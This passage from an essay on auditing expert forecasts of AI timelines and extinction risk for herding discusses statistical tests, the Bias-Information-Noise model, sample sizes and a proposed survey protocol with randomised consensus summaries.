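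- It needs a lot of movement. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their standard test only when the total is at least 3. That takes 1,200 changes of five percentage points. For extinction risk, it would take 7,500 changes from 3% to 5%.
- Noise matters more when real changes are small. Reporting errors of about five points add 0.005 to the apparent excess at each revision, twice what a genuine five-point change contributes.

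A bad result wouldn't point specifically to herding, either. People who cling to the consensus tend to revise their forecasts too little, but so do people who underreact to news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. AI forecasters could therefore revise too much in quiet months and too little after a major breakthrough, even if they never saw each other's forecasts.

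### Separating bias, information and noise

None of the methods so far can show whether experts' differences contain real evidence. The auditor needs outcomes to test that, and the best available substitute is a set of questions about AI that resolve soon.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains its model with coins. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. One forecaster learns the result of the first toss and says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Another learns the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first, and answers the same way. Their forecasts vary equally, but only the first forecaster's variation is related to the outcome, so it counts as information and the second forecaster's counts as noise. A third forecaster shows bias because she believes the coin favours heads and, with no information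 about the tosses, says 36% when the right answer is 25%.

For real events, the model assumes that something happens if a hidden quantity Z* is above zero, and that each forecaster acts on her own reading of it, Z. Then

- bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*;
- information is the covariance of Z with Z*;
- noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance.

Satopää and colleagues analyzed data from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community, using between 87 and 191 resolved questions for each comparison. They estimated that eliminating noise would remove roughly half of the forecasters' error, and that eliminating bias or supplying full information would each remove about a quarter.

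The comparison of teams with individuals is directly relevant to herding because team members could see and debate each other's forecasts. Among forecasters trained in probability, those in teams had less noise than those who worked alone (0.54 against 0.77), less bias (0.31 against 0.42) and more information (0.45 against 0.31). Contact between forecasters can therefore help a great deal, at least when organisers warn them about groupthink, as they did here.

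In an AI audit, one group would answer short-run questions blind and another would see each other's forecasts. The model also estimates how correlated forecasters' readings are. If seeing others' forecasts makes the readings more correlated and raises information, people have shared useful evidence. If correlation rises but information stays the same, they have probably copied each other's mistakes.

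The model works best when questions are largely unrelated. The tournament's questions ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice, and forecasts on different questions had an average correlation of only 0.12. Twenty questions about AI benchmarks would all depend on the same underlying progress, so they would provide much less evidence than twenty questions from the tournament.

### How many forecasts are enough?

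Short-run questions also allow the auditor to calculate the S statistic, provided that forecasters saw a consensus first. S estimates a proportion, so the usual formula for sample size applies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d from one half, at the 5% significance level, one needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

independent forecasts. Telling an S of 0.45 from 0.5 therefore takes about 784.

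One surprise can make everyone on a question miss in the same direction, so a panel of 400 people who answer two questions does not provide 784 independent forecasts. The formula for the effective number of experts also applies here, using the correlation between two people's results on the same question. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 for illustration.

| True S | Independent forecasts needed | Questions needed with 50 forecasters each | Questions needed with 339 forecasters each |
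|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 196 | 24 | 21 |
| 0.45 | 784 | 93 | 81 |
| 0.48 | 4,900 | 579 | 504 |

Increasing the panel from 50 people to LEAP's 339 reduces the number of questions needed by only a dozen when S is 0.45, so an auditor with a fixed budget should spend it on more questions and fewer people. The outcomes also have to fall on both sides of the consensus, which has been rare for AI benchmarks.

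By comparison, the experiment with random summaries needs only a couple of hundred people and one question, so it seems the obvious place to start.

### One protocol

A single panel can combine these methods. LEAP already surveys the same experts repeatedly, and the XPT collected people's predictions of each other's answers, so neither part would be new. The auditor should not work for an AI company. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about.

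1. Publish the planned analysis in advance, but describe the survey to participants as ordinary forecasting. People who know that someone is testing them for copying may refuse to move at all.
2. Ask for blind forecasts: a median date for HLMI, the probability of HLMI by each of three fixed years, and the probability of extinction. For each, collect an independent impression, an overall view, the main sources and a prediction of the panel's average.
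3. Show each expert the middle one of five randomly chosen blind forecasts, or nothing. Separately, assign experts at random to named or anonymous publication. Then let everyone revise.
4. Repeat the questions every few months for at least three rounds, and record what each expert has seen of earlier results. With three rounds, the auditor can check whether one-off noise explains the revisions.
5. Add about 100 short-run questions on varied AI subjects, such as prices, laws, accidents and sales as well as benchmarks. Keep one group blind on these questions and let another see the consensus.
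6. Publish the blind average, the revised average and the average with repeated sources counted once, so that readers can see how much the choice matters.

No single result would settle whether experts herd, but some combinations would be informative.

| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Revised dates follow the random summaries, and more so under people's own names | Herding to protect reputation or fit in | Named experts think harder about what they saw |
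| Revised dates follow the summaries equally in both groups | Experts use other people's dates as evidence | Habitual deference, even in private |
| Summaries have no effect, but blind dates are close together | Shared evidence, or copying before the audit | A shared bias, for example from the wording |
| Most overall views depend on one or two sources | The panel is worth far fewer experts than it has members | The sources really are better informed |
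| The average forecast is well before the average prediction of it | Private evidence points to earlier dates | Experts misjudge their colleagues |
| First-round distance from the consensus predicts the move between rounds two and three | Gradual movement towards the consensus | Slow updating on shared news |
| Probabilities move more than uncertainty falls | Overreaction | Noise |
| On short-run questions, seeing others makes forecasts more alike but no better informed | Copied mistakes | Too few questions to detect a gain in information |

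### Objections to the audit

Some experts will object that a panel shouldn't ask for independent forecasts. An AI researcher who used Cotra's model but ignored what neuroscientists think about the brain's computation would make a worse forecast. An independent impression formed in half an hour may be mostly noise, and the tournament teams did better than people who worked alone. This is a good argument against publishing only blind forecasts but a weaker one against collecting them, because experts still get to revise, and a reader who has both numbers can see how much of the final forecast came from other people. The disagreement is about how much private evidence AI experts have. If they have little, the panel would do better to find the few people who have studied the question and examine their arguments.

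The objection that experts can't report what influenced them is harder to answer. Random summaries avoid self-reports but measure only new influences, and most of the copying may have happened years ago, in conversation or on Twitter. Questions about sources cover those years but depend on experts' memory and honesty. The hypothetical question about METR's data helps with known sources, but an auditor can't ask about a source that nobody has thought of. An audit that finds little influence would therefore show that experts don't copy much now, but it wouldn't explain how they originally came to agree.

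Forecasters' behaviour on short-run questions may also be a poor guide to their behaviour on long-run ones. Forecasters who expect a score within months have reasons to be careful, and sometimes to gamble. In the tournament, superforecasters became overconfident in the last days before questions closed. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to come first, an incentive that people forecasting 2047 don't have.

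The auditor can test part of this by running the random-summary experiment on questions about next year as well as on HLMI. If w is 0.3 for both, it is more reasonable to apply the short-run findings about noise and information to the long-run forecasts. If w is 0.1 for next year's benchmark scores and 0.6 for HLMI, the short-run results are little help in understanding how experts arrive at their HLMI dates.
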